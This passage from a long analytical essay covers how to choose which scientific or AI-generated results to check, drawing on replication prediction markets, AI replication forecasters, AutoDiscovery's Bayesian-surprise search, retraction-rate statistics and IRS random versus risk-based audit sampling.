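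Ten of the top 12 findings replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). Re-testing the bottom group would therefore have uncovered eight failures, compared with two in the top group. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for their replication rates overlap (52% to 98% for the top group and 10% to 65% for the bottom).

The two random draws gave traders a reason to trade on studies they expected to end up in the middle, because traders earn money only on studies that someone re-tests. Each middle study had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the researchers multiplied the payoffs on the two they drew by 8.5. Horvitz and Thompson used the same weighting to estimate totals from samples drawn with unequal probabilities.

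The draws also show how little the researchers could learn from the market about the studies they didn't choose for their prices. Both of the randomly drawn studies failed to replicate. Of the 26 re-tested studies, 14 (54%) replicated, but that rate doesn't describe all 41, because the researchers chose most of the 26 for their extreme prices. The rate for all 41 could be anywhere from 34% to 71%, depending on how many of the 15 untested studies would replicate.

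### AI forecasters

Machines have done worse than people at this task. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* that the three AI systems SCORE's researchers built to predict replication could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but was not accurate enough to use on its own. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on papers before publication, describes a later market in which only computer programs traded. Its prices for all 30 test claims fell between about 0.62 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate.

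The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored each team by the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The table combines the results from that post with those in the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*.

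| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a constant 0.5 | Claims that replicated | Success rate, highest-scored fifth | Success rate, lowest-scored fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 52% | 4 points above the lowest fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 55% | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 46% | 61% | 29% |

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the teams' median accuracy was 51% in the first round and 63% in the second. Guessing the same outcome every time would have been right 52% and 55% of the time. The medians slightly overstate the teams' accuracy because the table counts only each team's best entry.

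The first two rounds used claims from the same project, SCORE, and the organisers gave the teams the first round's outcomes before the second began. The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and the teams' probabilities became less reliable, particularly when the teams were confident that a claim would succeed. The probabilities still ranked the claims fairly well. About 71% of the lowest-scored fifth failed, compared with 54% of all the claims. The ranking is enough for choosing what to read, but estimating how many results are wrong requires accurate probabilities. Results from a new AI system may differ from past social science far more than the health behaviour claims did.

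In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models answer as if they were participants in 14 studies, then checked whether the original effects appeared. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so always predicting success would be right 64% of the time. If F1 counts successes as the true cases, that strategy would score 78%, slightly more than the best model.

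*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports that models predicted the results of 276 published economics experiments with 78% accuracy. They did worst on topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. That accuracy would be impressive if there were two equally common outcomes, but if 78% of the experiments had the same outcome, a model could match it by predicting that outcome every time. Some of the published results may also have been in the models' training data.

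### Why surprising results fail more often

Surprise is a simpler basis for a forecast, because a reader needs only a sense of what was likely beforehand. In the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 psychology project, results that raters found more surprising were less likely to replicate, with a correlation of about −0.24. The correlation is weak, but it is in the direction Bayes' rule predicts.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being true. Their tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect 80% of real effects, and a false positive rate of 5%. They will get 80 positive results from the 100 true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are wrong. If half of the hypotheses are true, there are 400 true positives and 25 false ones, and only 6% are wrong. In general, if *q* is the chance that a hypothesis is true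 before the test,

$$\text{share of positive results that are wrong} = \frac{0.05\,(1-q)}{0.05\,(1-q) + 0.80\,q}$$

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 positive results. Fifty are surprising, with a 10% prior chance of being true, and the other 950 had a 50% prior chance. About 18 of the surprising results are wrong, compared with about 56 of the others. A reader who catches every error in what they read will find about 18 in the 50 surprising results, but only about four in 50 results chosen at random. Someone who reads only the surprising results will still miss the other 56 errors, about three quarters of the total.

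Surprise flags catch an even smaller share of the errors if the AI system tries many analyses and reports the best one. If this raises the false positive rate to 30%, about 39 of the surprising results and 259 of the others will be wrong. The flags then cover only 13% of the errors, because this practice produces false results that agree with expectations as well as ones that don't.

A result that finds no effect can also be surprising. If people were 90% sure of an effect and a test with 80% power finds nothing, there is a 65% chance that the effect exists and the test missed it.

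### Checking only what looks wrong

Reading only the surprising results can also introduce a bias. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 drugs, half of which work. It wrongly rejects 50 good drugs and wrongly approves 50 useless ones, so it reports the correct total of 500 working drugs. Its readers expected most of the drugs to work, so they recheck all 500 rejections and correct the 50 mistakes. This halves the number of errors, but the reported total rises to 550, and all the remaining errors are useless drugs reported as working.

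Richard Feynman described this habit in a 1974 speech at Caltech. Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops, and his value, published in 1913, was about 0.6% too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists reported values that were each a little higher than the last, and they looked harder for mistakes when a number was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his.

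The history supports only part of this story. Millikan's value was too low, and physicists accepted it for years. But much of the correction came around 1930, when physicists derived the electron's charge from X-ray measurements, got a clearly higher value and traced the disagreement to the viscosity of air. Feynman gave no figures for the gradual rise he described. The episode illustrates how selective checking could preserve an error, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

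Physicists address this problem with *blind analysis*. They hide the answer from themselves until they have finished checking the method, for example by having software add a secret number to every result. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, two people outside the team set the frequency of a clock that the measurement depended on and kept it secret. The team could not calculate the true answer until it had settled its analysis, so it could not look harder for mistakes when a result was unwelcome.

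People who check AI-written data analyses could do something similar. Software could randomly swap the labels of the treatment and control groups, so that a reader checks the code without knowing whether the drug helped. Blinding is harder in mathematics, because a reader has to know what a proof claims. But someone could mix flagged proofs with randomly chosen unflagged ones and hide which are which, so that readers give both the same scrutiny. Blinding does not help readers notice a mistake they would otherwise miss, and it cannot correct a selection rule that excludes expected results.

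### A system that searches for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) quantifies surprise so that a machine can search for it. Given a dataset but no research question, the system proposes hypotheses and writes and runs code to test them. Before each test, it prompts a language model 30 times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. It prompts the model 30 more times after showing it the result, and combines the two sets of answers. The more the model's belief changes, the greater the *Bayesian surprise*.

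For example, suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the test and three times out of 30 after it. To avoid extreme estimates, the calculation adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false". The belief starts at 25/32, or 78%, and falls to 28/62, or 45%, when the later answers are pooled with the earlier ones. The original version counted a result as surprising only if the belief crossed 50%, as it does here. The system then explores more hypotheses related to the surprising ones, while still trying some new directions.

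In tests on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering then judged 1,620 hypotheses from four of the datasets, with three people judging each one. They found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian search surprising, compared with 11%, 15% and 21% when the system instead pursued hypotheses that the language model rated surprising, interesting or useful, respectively.

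The search was no better than the alternatives at finding interesting results. The judges rated 73% of its hypotheses interesting, compared with 73% to 76% for the other three searches, and 79% useful, compared with 78% to 80%. The search selects for results that differ from the model's predictions, which can include discoveries and errors.

Agarwal and colleagues also had two people check 175 of the system's experiments on one dataset. About 98% were valid tests of their hypotheses, and about 98% of the programs carried out the plan faithfully. But a valid experiment, carried out faithfully, can still produce a false positive. If all 500 hypotheses in a run were false, a 5% false positive rate would make about 25 of them look true. A mislabelled column in the data could also change the model's belief as much as a real discovery would.

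The model's own beliefs don't reliably prevent such errors. In a test added in February 2026, a model was initially 96% confident that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its confidence fell to 51%, about what would be expected with no prior belief. When the system explicitly combined the old and new answers, confidence stayed at 74%.

A result can get a high surprise score without contradicting expectations. *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), a post by Ai2, which helped develop the system, describes a finding that two mutations occur together in breast cancers less often than expected by chance. The model's belief in the finding rose from 50% to 82%, so there was no initial expectation either way. Such results may be worth reading because they are new, but the argument that surprising results are more often wrong applies less strongly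 to them.

People need further evidence to separate discoveries from errors. Ai2 (2026) reported in September that AutoDiscovery had found unexpected immune activity in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer. Researchers found the same pattern in a separate group of patients, then examined tumour samples and saw immune cells around the tumours. This is one success that Ai2, the system's developer, chose to publicise. Users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses with the system by late May.

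Testing surprising results on a second dataset can efficiently filter them before an expert spends days on them. Under the earlier assumptions, a positive result with a 10% prior chance of being true has a 36% chance of being wrong after one test, but only about 3% after it passes a second, independent test. But if the same faulty code analyses both datasets, the second test may repeat the mistake.

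## Where scrutiny falls when nobody plans it

Most published science has no rule for choosing which results get close study. Researchers read what interests them, and when they find a serious fault, some tell the journal or post a comment on PubPeer. The journal may then correct the paper or retract it to warn readers not to rely on it. These comments, corrections and retractions are a rough record of where unplanned reading has found errors.

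Journals retract very few papers. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) counts just over 49,000 retractions among nearly 42 million articles published between 2000 and 2024, or about 12 per 10,000. Serious faults are probably much more common. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 articles, 3.8% of which contained inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of those cases looked deliberate, which is about 190 per 10,000 articles for this one kind of fault, although the two rates come from different sets of papers.

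### Equal error rates, unequal retraction rates

A journal normally retracts a faulty paper only if someone examines it, notices the fault and gets the editors to act. If journals never retract sound papers, then

$$\text{retraction rate} = \text{error rate} \times \text{chance someone looks} \times \text{chance they notice} \times \text{chance the journal acts}$$

Suppose two journals have each published 10,000 papers, including 200 that deserve retraction. The first journal is famous, and people closely examine 100 of its faulty papers. They notice the fault in 40, and the editors retract 20. The second journal has few readers, and people closely examine 10 of its faulty papers. They notice the fault in 4, and the editors retract 1. The famous journal's retraction rate is 20 times as high as the other's, although their error rates are equal.

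If the obscure journal had 800 faulty papers instead of 200, the same habits would produce only four retractions. Anyone who ranked the journals by retractions would still pick the wrong one as less reliable.

### Publishers, fields and countries

Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from the Retraction Watch database. The table shows six of the ten publishers.

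| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 publications | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 |

Hindawi's retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's, but much of it comes from one campaign. Retractions surged around the time that Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2023 and investigated its journals. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* puts the number for 2023 at more than 8,000, though those papers were just as faulty before anyone investigated them.

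ACM, a society of computer scientists, has retracted 354 of its some 626,000 publications. It retracted 347 of them in a single quarter of 2021, nearly all because of compromised peer review at two conferences. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", so the low rate outside that quarter, only seven papers, may reflect reluctance to retract as much as the quality of the papers.

Even a long list of retractions may not help people find similar errors. According to Oppenlaender, 9,526 of IEEE's retraction notices give little or no information about the cause.

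Fields differ by a factor of about ten. *Mapping Academic Integrity* gives a rate of 34 per 10,000 for electrical engineering and computer science and about 3.5 for physics. Countries also differ widely. In Oppenlaender's data, authors in China appear on 65% of the retractions but only 16.5% of the publications. One likely reason is that Chinese hospitals have required doctors to publish papers to be promoted, which creates demand for fraudulent papers. But investigators who know this may also look harder at papers from Chinese hospitals, and the retraction counts alone can't show how much each contributes.

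The delay before retraction makes it harder to compare papers from different years. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, a 2026 analysis of 582 retracted papers, finds that journals retracted newer papers sooner after publication (correlation −0.56). Some of this is inevitable, because no journal could yet have taken ten years to retract a paper from 2023. For the same reason, recent papers will seem more reliable than they are until slower investigations finish.

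### Whether famous journals attract errors or readers

Journals with a high impact factor, a score based on citations to their recent papers, tend to have higher retraction rates. *Deep impact*, a 2013 review, offers two explanations. Pressure to publish in top journals may make the work there less reliable, and their larger readership may catch more of the errors.

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, doubts that wider readership does much to explain why famous journals have more retractions. Citing a paper is far easier than forcing a retraction, so if readership were the main cause, journal rank should predict citations even better than it predicts retractions. Instead, rank accounts for just under 80% of the variation in retractions and only about 20% of that in citations. But the argument assumes that the same kind of reading leads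 to citations and retractions. One determined critic can bring about a retraction, while a high citation count takes hundreds of people, most of whom are not looking for faults.

There is some direct evidence that scrutiny matters. *The ability of different peer review procedures to flag problematic publications* (2018) reports significantly more retractions in journals that make it easier for readers to comment, especially on the journal's own site. However, those journals could also be more willing to retract for other reasons.

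Brembs's better evidence comes from unretracted papers. When researchers apply the same test to every paper, the errors they find don't depend on how many readers each journal has. The results vary by type of error, but none suggests that papers in famous journals need no checking. Higher-ranking journals publish fewer duplicated images, but their psychology and neuroscience papers contain more wrong *p*-values that change a conclusion. Journals with above-average rates of gene-name errors also rank higher, perhaps because they publish longer gene lists. In crystallography, *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* published molecular models of below-average quality, even after allowing for how difficult the molecules were.

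Counts of retracted authors are even harder to interpret. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) reports that 3.3% of the 217,097 scientists with the highest career-long citation scores had at least one retraction. Those with retractions had also published more papers, and each additional paper is another chance of a retraction.

### Separating the factors

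Richardson and colleagues used minor corrections to measure how closely people reread a field. They compared related areas of RNA biology and found that journals published corrections for 1.5% to 2.5% of papers in every area, but retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to a peak of about 4% for some types of RNA. If closer reading alone explained the difference, correction rates should have varied too. The method is less reliable if different people are responsible for corrections and retractions, since authors often correct their own small mistakes while outsiders look for fraud.

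Comments on PubPeer can help separate how often readers notice problems from how often journals act on them. *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (Lou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 153,943 papers on RNA molecules that do not carry instructions for proteins. Journals had retracted 1.92% of them, and 5.92% had comments, about one retraction for every three papers with comments. The averages across science were 0.08% and 0.27%, which is nearly the same ratio. The field's high retraction rate therefore seems to come from more faults or more critics rather than unusually strict editors.

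Journals differ widely in how they respond to critics' comments. *Oncotarget* had 353 papers with comments in this field but only 16 retractions, about a seventh of the field's usual ratio. Because comments can be wrong or trivial, Lou and colleagues read those on 100 randomly chosen papers that journals had not retracted. Comments on 95 of the papers raised serious concerns, such as manipulated images, fabricated data or missing ethical approval. The researchers did not establish how many of the accusations were true.

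A legal threat created something close to an experiment on the last factor. In 2012 Paul Brookes ran an anonymous blog about suspicious images and data in biology papers. When threats forced it to close in January 2013, he had publicised 274 papers and was ready to publicise another 223. Brookes (2014) reports in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* that the anonymous informants had also written to the journals, universities and funders about the papers in both groups. By December 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the publicised papers but only 3.1% of the others.

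Someone had noticed a problem in each of the 497 papers, so the sevenfold difference arose after the problems were noticed. Brookes could not confirm that every complaint reached the journal, and the unpublicised complaints were slightly newer, so editors had had less time to act on them. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole gap. Two journals with equal error rates and equally alert readers could therefore have very different correction rates just because one journal's critics speak in public.

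### A few persistent checkers

Much of this work falls to volunteers. For *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Someone had commented on 58% of them on PubPeer beforehand. Ten people had, between them, posted the first comment on 27% of the papers, or about 216.

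A comment that preceded a retraction did not necessarily cause it, and many commenters use changing pseudonyms, so the ten could be responsible for more or less than Bishop's figure. Still, if a handful of volunteers had chosen other work, the record of errors in highly cited science would be quite different. That record probably also overrepresents the kinds of error they know how to find. Anyone with a good eye can spot duplicated images, but finding a wrong statistical model may require the data and a specialist.

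People who persistently check papers for problems often follow an author from one paper to the next. Retraction Watch's *Meet the scientific sleuths* (2018) describes how John Carlisle helped expose statistical anomalies in the work of Yoshitaka Fujii, who had 183 retractions by then. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) attributes a fifth of all retracted randomised trials to six authors, and reports that their trials took longer to retract than other people's. Some of this concentration is real, because a person who fabricates one trial may fabricate others. Some arises because investigators who catch an author go on to examine the rest of that author's papers, without giving other authors' work the same scrutiny.

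Most complaints lead to no visible correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications that people had reported on PubPeer. Journals had corrected only 21.5% of them.

### How much organised fraud journals retract

Richardson and colleagues studied *paper mills*, businesses that mass-produce fabricated or poor-quality papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. They used PubPeer reports to link papers that shared images, then kept only networks of at least 30 papers, which contained 2,213 papers in total. Shared images on this scale imply that the studies did not happen as described. Critics had already publicly identified the problem in each paper, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of them, leaving about 1,460 unretracted.

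Editors' names also offered evidence of the fraud. The journal *PLOS ONE* discloses who accepted each paper, and Richardson and colleagues looked for editors whose papers were retracted or drew comments more often than chance would explain. They added a few authors who had repeatedly sent papers to those editors and had also served as editors. This made 45 people, or 0.25% of the journal's editors, who had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The last figure is high partly because the method selected editors with many retractions, and perhaps also because the journal, once it suspected some of an editor's papers, inspected the rest. Even so, the other papers these editors handled are a sensible place for investigators to look next, including any that nobody has read.

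The number of suspected paper-mill products has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all publications. At those rates, the number of suspected papers would grow 16-fold in six years and retractions about 3.5-fold. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have become better at detecting fraud that was always there. If so, fraud has grown more slowly than these figures suggest, and the older literature contains more undetected fraud than it appears to.

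Lou and colleagues found signs of problems in papers that had drawn no public criticism. In one cluster of papers with similar wording, mostly about the bone cancer osteosarcoma, they ran image-checking software on the 325 papers that had no comments or retractions, and it flagged 124 for suspected duplication. They chose a suspicious cluster and did not treat the flags as proof, so the share flagged is not an error rate for the field.

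They also report retraction rates of about 20% for papers on RNAs with ten or fewer publications, compared with 5.7% for one RNA with 574. They suggest that reviewers have less knowledge to draw on when judging claims about obscure molecules. However, judging by their counts, they appear to have included only RNAs with at least one retraction. For an RNA with ten or fewer papers, a single retraction already makes the rate at least 10%, so the true contrast may be much smaller.

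### Whether researchers stop citing failed findings

Attention does not always move away from findings that fail to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that succeeded, and the gap remained after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

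Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and found no sign that failed papers were cited more. Raff objected that the original statistical model assumes the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, when the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. However, the original analysis of total citations used standard errors that allow for extra variance, which weakens the objection. Raff also used 139 papers, being unable to work out how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had selected their 80. They seem to have kept only papers with prediction-market prices. If adding the other 59 papers removes the citation gap, the gap is not a dependable feature of failed research.

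Other results suggest the opposite. Raff found that medical and machine-learning papers that could be reproduced received more citations, and *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* (2023) reports that reproducible models published from 2013 to 2020 received 3.4 more citations on average. Citation counts are therefore a poor guide to whether a paper is wrong, although they show how many people may be relying on it.

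The evidence is clearer that a failed replication has only a modest effect on citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared 228 papers with their own earlier citation records, which avoids comparing popular papers with unpopular ones. After a failed replication, papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, about 14% below the predicted 24.1. Retraction has a stronger effect, cutting citations by more than half, according to *Self-correction in science* (2022). Even so, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) reports that researchers continued to cite about 70% of 887 retracted microRNA articles.

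### Errors in papers that few people read

Attention to prominent work, such as OpenAI's withdrawn manuscript on the Hodge conjecture, protects the results that most people use. But prominent work does not always get a proper test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (2024) found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies.

Far more papers receive little attention. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) notes that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations within three years. It argues for accepting many unreliable findings at first and replicating only those that attract interest, to avoid spending money re-testing claims that no one will use.

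Checking only prominent results can work well if obscure results are wrong about as often. Suppose 100 prominent results each support 50 later papers, 900 obscure results each support two, and 5% of each group are wrong. The five prominent errors affect 250 later papers and the 45 obscure ones affect 90, so careful readers who check only the prominent results prevent 74% of the damage. But if 20% of the obscure results were wrong, those errors would affect 360 later papers, more than the prominent errors do.

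Machines can further weaken the case for concentrating on prominent results. If an AI system uses each of the 1,000 results once, an obscure error does as much damage as a prominent one. At the original 5% error rate, checking the prominent results would remove only five of the 50 errors the system uses. An obscure error matters less only while few people or machines rely on it, and the people who left it unchecked may not know when that changes.

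Retractions don't always reach machines either. *Predicting retracted research* (2025) found that OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of papers, had failed to mark 7.54% of the retracted articles in its dataset. A system that used those labels to exclude bad papers would have treated the unmarked ones as sound. Crossref, which registers papers' identifiers, has since added the Retraction Watch records to its data, which should reduce the gap. But neither catalogue can include errors that nobody has found. Random audits have not made up for this, because even SCORE sampled only fairly prominent journals.

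## Tax and financial audits that mix random and risk-based selection

Tax agencies have for decades audited some returns at random and many more because they looked wrong, whereas people rarely check obscure scientific papers at random. The agencies' records offer the best comparison of random and risk-based selection in everyday use.

### How the IRS chooses returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, runs *operational audits* to recover unpaid tax. It selects returns for these audits using risk scores, fixed rules and examiners' judgement, and examiners usually check only a few suspicious items. It also runs *research audits* through its National Research Program. For these, it groups returns by income and credits claimed, draws a random sample from each group, and has examiners check nearly every line. For tax year 2014, the IRS carried out about 780,000 operational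 audits, covering 0.5% of 148 million returns, and research audits made up about 2% of all audited returns (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*).

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It put the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, about 15% of the tax owed, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. The random audits also supply the data for a score that predicts which returns an audit would change significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an operational audit. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS does not use operational audits to build this score or to estimate the tax gap.

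Selecting 2% of audits at random is enough for the IRS because that amounts to well over 10,000 returns. If researchers in a field can read only 50 proofs, 2% is just one proof, so they need to select a much larger share at random.

The IRS's random sample has shrunk. The National Research Program, which replaced the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, began with about 45,000 returns for 2001. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* calls this the first study of taxpayer compliance since 1988. From 2007 to 2014 the IRS sampled between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year, but by 2017 it had cut the number to about 4,000 for lack of resources. Since tax year 2020 it has used AI models to help choose the returns. For 2021 it drew 1,500 at random from groups based partly on how much each return might reveal about unfamiliar kinds of error, and it picked the other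 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. Other things being equal, the margin of error with 1,500 random returns is about three times as wide as with 14,200.

Risk-based auditing also shrank when the IRS lost staff in 2025. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports figures from the Treasury's inspector general for the IRS. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion in a year, and the IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals. Its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 to 17,517 by January 2026.

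The IRS planned to publish a new tax gap report in summer 2026, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported on 17 November that it had still not been published. The latest estimate, for 2022, is $606 billion after late payments and enforcement. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, this estimate relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, which the IRS adjusted to match 2022 filing patterns. It cannot show whether taxpayers have cheated more in response to the IRS staff cuts.

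The UK's tax authority, HMRC, has a similar random enquiry programme, which it uses to estimate the shortfall from people who file their own returns and from employers who deduct tax from wages (*Tax gaps*, 2024). HMRC (2026) put the whole UK tax gap at 6.4% for 2024–25 and said its compliance work had collected or protected £48 billion. The UK percentage is not directly comparable with the American one because the two agencies cover different taxes and allow differently for errors their examiners miss.

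### What examiners miss

That allowance makes up almost half of one of the largest parts of the US estimate. The IRS would estimate from the random audits alone that individuals underreport $145 billion of tax a year. It raises this to $278 billion to include what examiners miss, which implies that examiners detect only about 52% of underreported tax.

The IRS calculates the adjustment by comparing examiners with one another. If one examiner finds hidden business income on 30% of returns and another finds it on 15% of similar returns, the IRS infers that the second is probably missing some. This comparison can't reveal a problem that every examiner misses, a weakness it shares with the capture-recapture estimates that proofreaders use. In a pilot, specialists in the finances of very wealthy people and the program's usual examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million.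 The two groups generally found different problems, so the usual adjustment may leave out much of what the specialists would find.

The method also needs a lot of data about each examiner. HMRC tried it on the UK's random enquiries but had to give up because each caseworker had too few cases. It also decided not to use the American adjustment factors, which the IRS had calculated for groups that do not match UK taxpayers.

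IRS officials told GAO that they cannot test the adjustment directly because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. People who check AI-written results can check the same result more than once, so they can use second readers and planted errors.

### Why a risk score needs random audits

Suppose an agency can audit 500 returns a year and has to choose between restaurant owners and landlords. 10% of restaurant owners' returns and 20% of landlords' returns are wrong, but the agency initially believes the rates are 12% and 8%, so it audits 500 restaurant owners and finds errors in 50 of their returns. It lowers its estimate for restaurant owners to 10%, which is still above its 8% estimate for landlords, so it audits restaurant owners again the next year.

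The agency's estimate for restaurant owners gets more precise each year, but its estimate for landlords stays at 8% because it never audits them. The agency finds about 50 errors a year when it could find 100. If it had audited 50 randomly chosen landlords in the first year, it would probably have found about ten errors and switched to auditing landlords.

A similar bias can arise within a group. If examiners audit only the restaurant owners whose returns look odd, they may find errors in 30% of those returns. A score based on those audits would exaggerate the risk from ordinary restaurant owners. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because they know the right answer only for the cases someone chose to check.

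The same thing could happen to a laboratory that uses readers' findings to choose which AI-written results they read next. If the readers start with long proofs, they will find errors there, and the score will keep selecting more long proofs. The laboratory might not learn for years that the short data analyses are worse.

The IRS avoids this loop by building its main score only from random audits, but this means ignoring most of its audit results. Henderson and colleagues found in simulations that adding data from non-random audits helped. The Treasury's inspector general has also urged the IRS to use more audit results in its AI selection models, because the current models lead to many audits that change nothing, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. The IRS can safely use both kinds of data if it keeps auditing some returns at random, which would expose a group that had wrongly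 received low scores.

Staff cuts make this harder. IRS officials warned in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that fewer audits will mean less data for training new models, or for retraining old ones when a change in the law leads to new kinds of error.

### Choosing for revenue and measurement together

Because the IRS separates its research audits from its operational ones, it gets little revenue from the research audits and no estimate of the tax gap from the operational ones. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate the tax gap.

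*Adaptive Bin Sampling* first uses a statistical model to predict how much tax an audit of each return would recover. It may select a few returns with the highest predictions for guaranteed audits. It then groups the remaining returns by similar predictions, allots audits to each group in proportion to its average risk score, and draws returns at random within each group.

Suppose there are 10,000 returns and 600 audits. The method might assign 360 audits to the 1,000 riskiest returns, 180 to the next 3,000 and 60 to the safest 6,000. A return in the riskiest group has a 36% chance of an audit, and one in the safest group has a 1% chance. Because every return has a known, nonzero chance of an audit, the researchers can weight the results to estimate the average for all 10,000. They can also adjust how strongly the method favours risky returns.

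They tested it on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. Each year a program could choose 600 returns out of more than 10,000. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data. In the table, bias is how far the estimates of average underreporting were from the truth on average, and spread is how much the estimates varied between repetitions.

| How the program chose returns | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
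|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The steadier version of the new method found more than three times as much tax as random selection and had almost no bias. But its estimates varied 1.7 times as much as those from a fully random sample, because a few audits of low-risk returns represented thousands of others.

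Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, but a biased estimate can be closer to the truth in a single year. The typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 25% for the steadier version of the new method and about 10% for the program that audited the cases with the highest predictions plus some random ones and estimated the average with a model. Over several years, though, an unbiased method's errors tend to cancel, while a bias that is always in the same direction remains. Measuring a bias also requires an unbiased estimate for comparison.

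The test was easier than real tax enforcement in one important way. The program could choose only from returns that the IRS had already drawn at random, a small and varied set that changed every year. Even a program that always picked the returns with the highest predictions therefore saw many kinds of return. Henderson and colleagues warn that such a program might not see enough variety in a larger population.

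People who read AI-written results could use the same method. They would need to decide in advance how much uncertainty they can accept in their estimate, because that determines how many hours they must spend on results that are probably fine.

### How the target of a score changes who gets audited

A risk score can also go wrong because its designers chose the wrong thing for it to predict. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers in 2014, although the IRS does not record race or use it in its selection rules.

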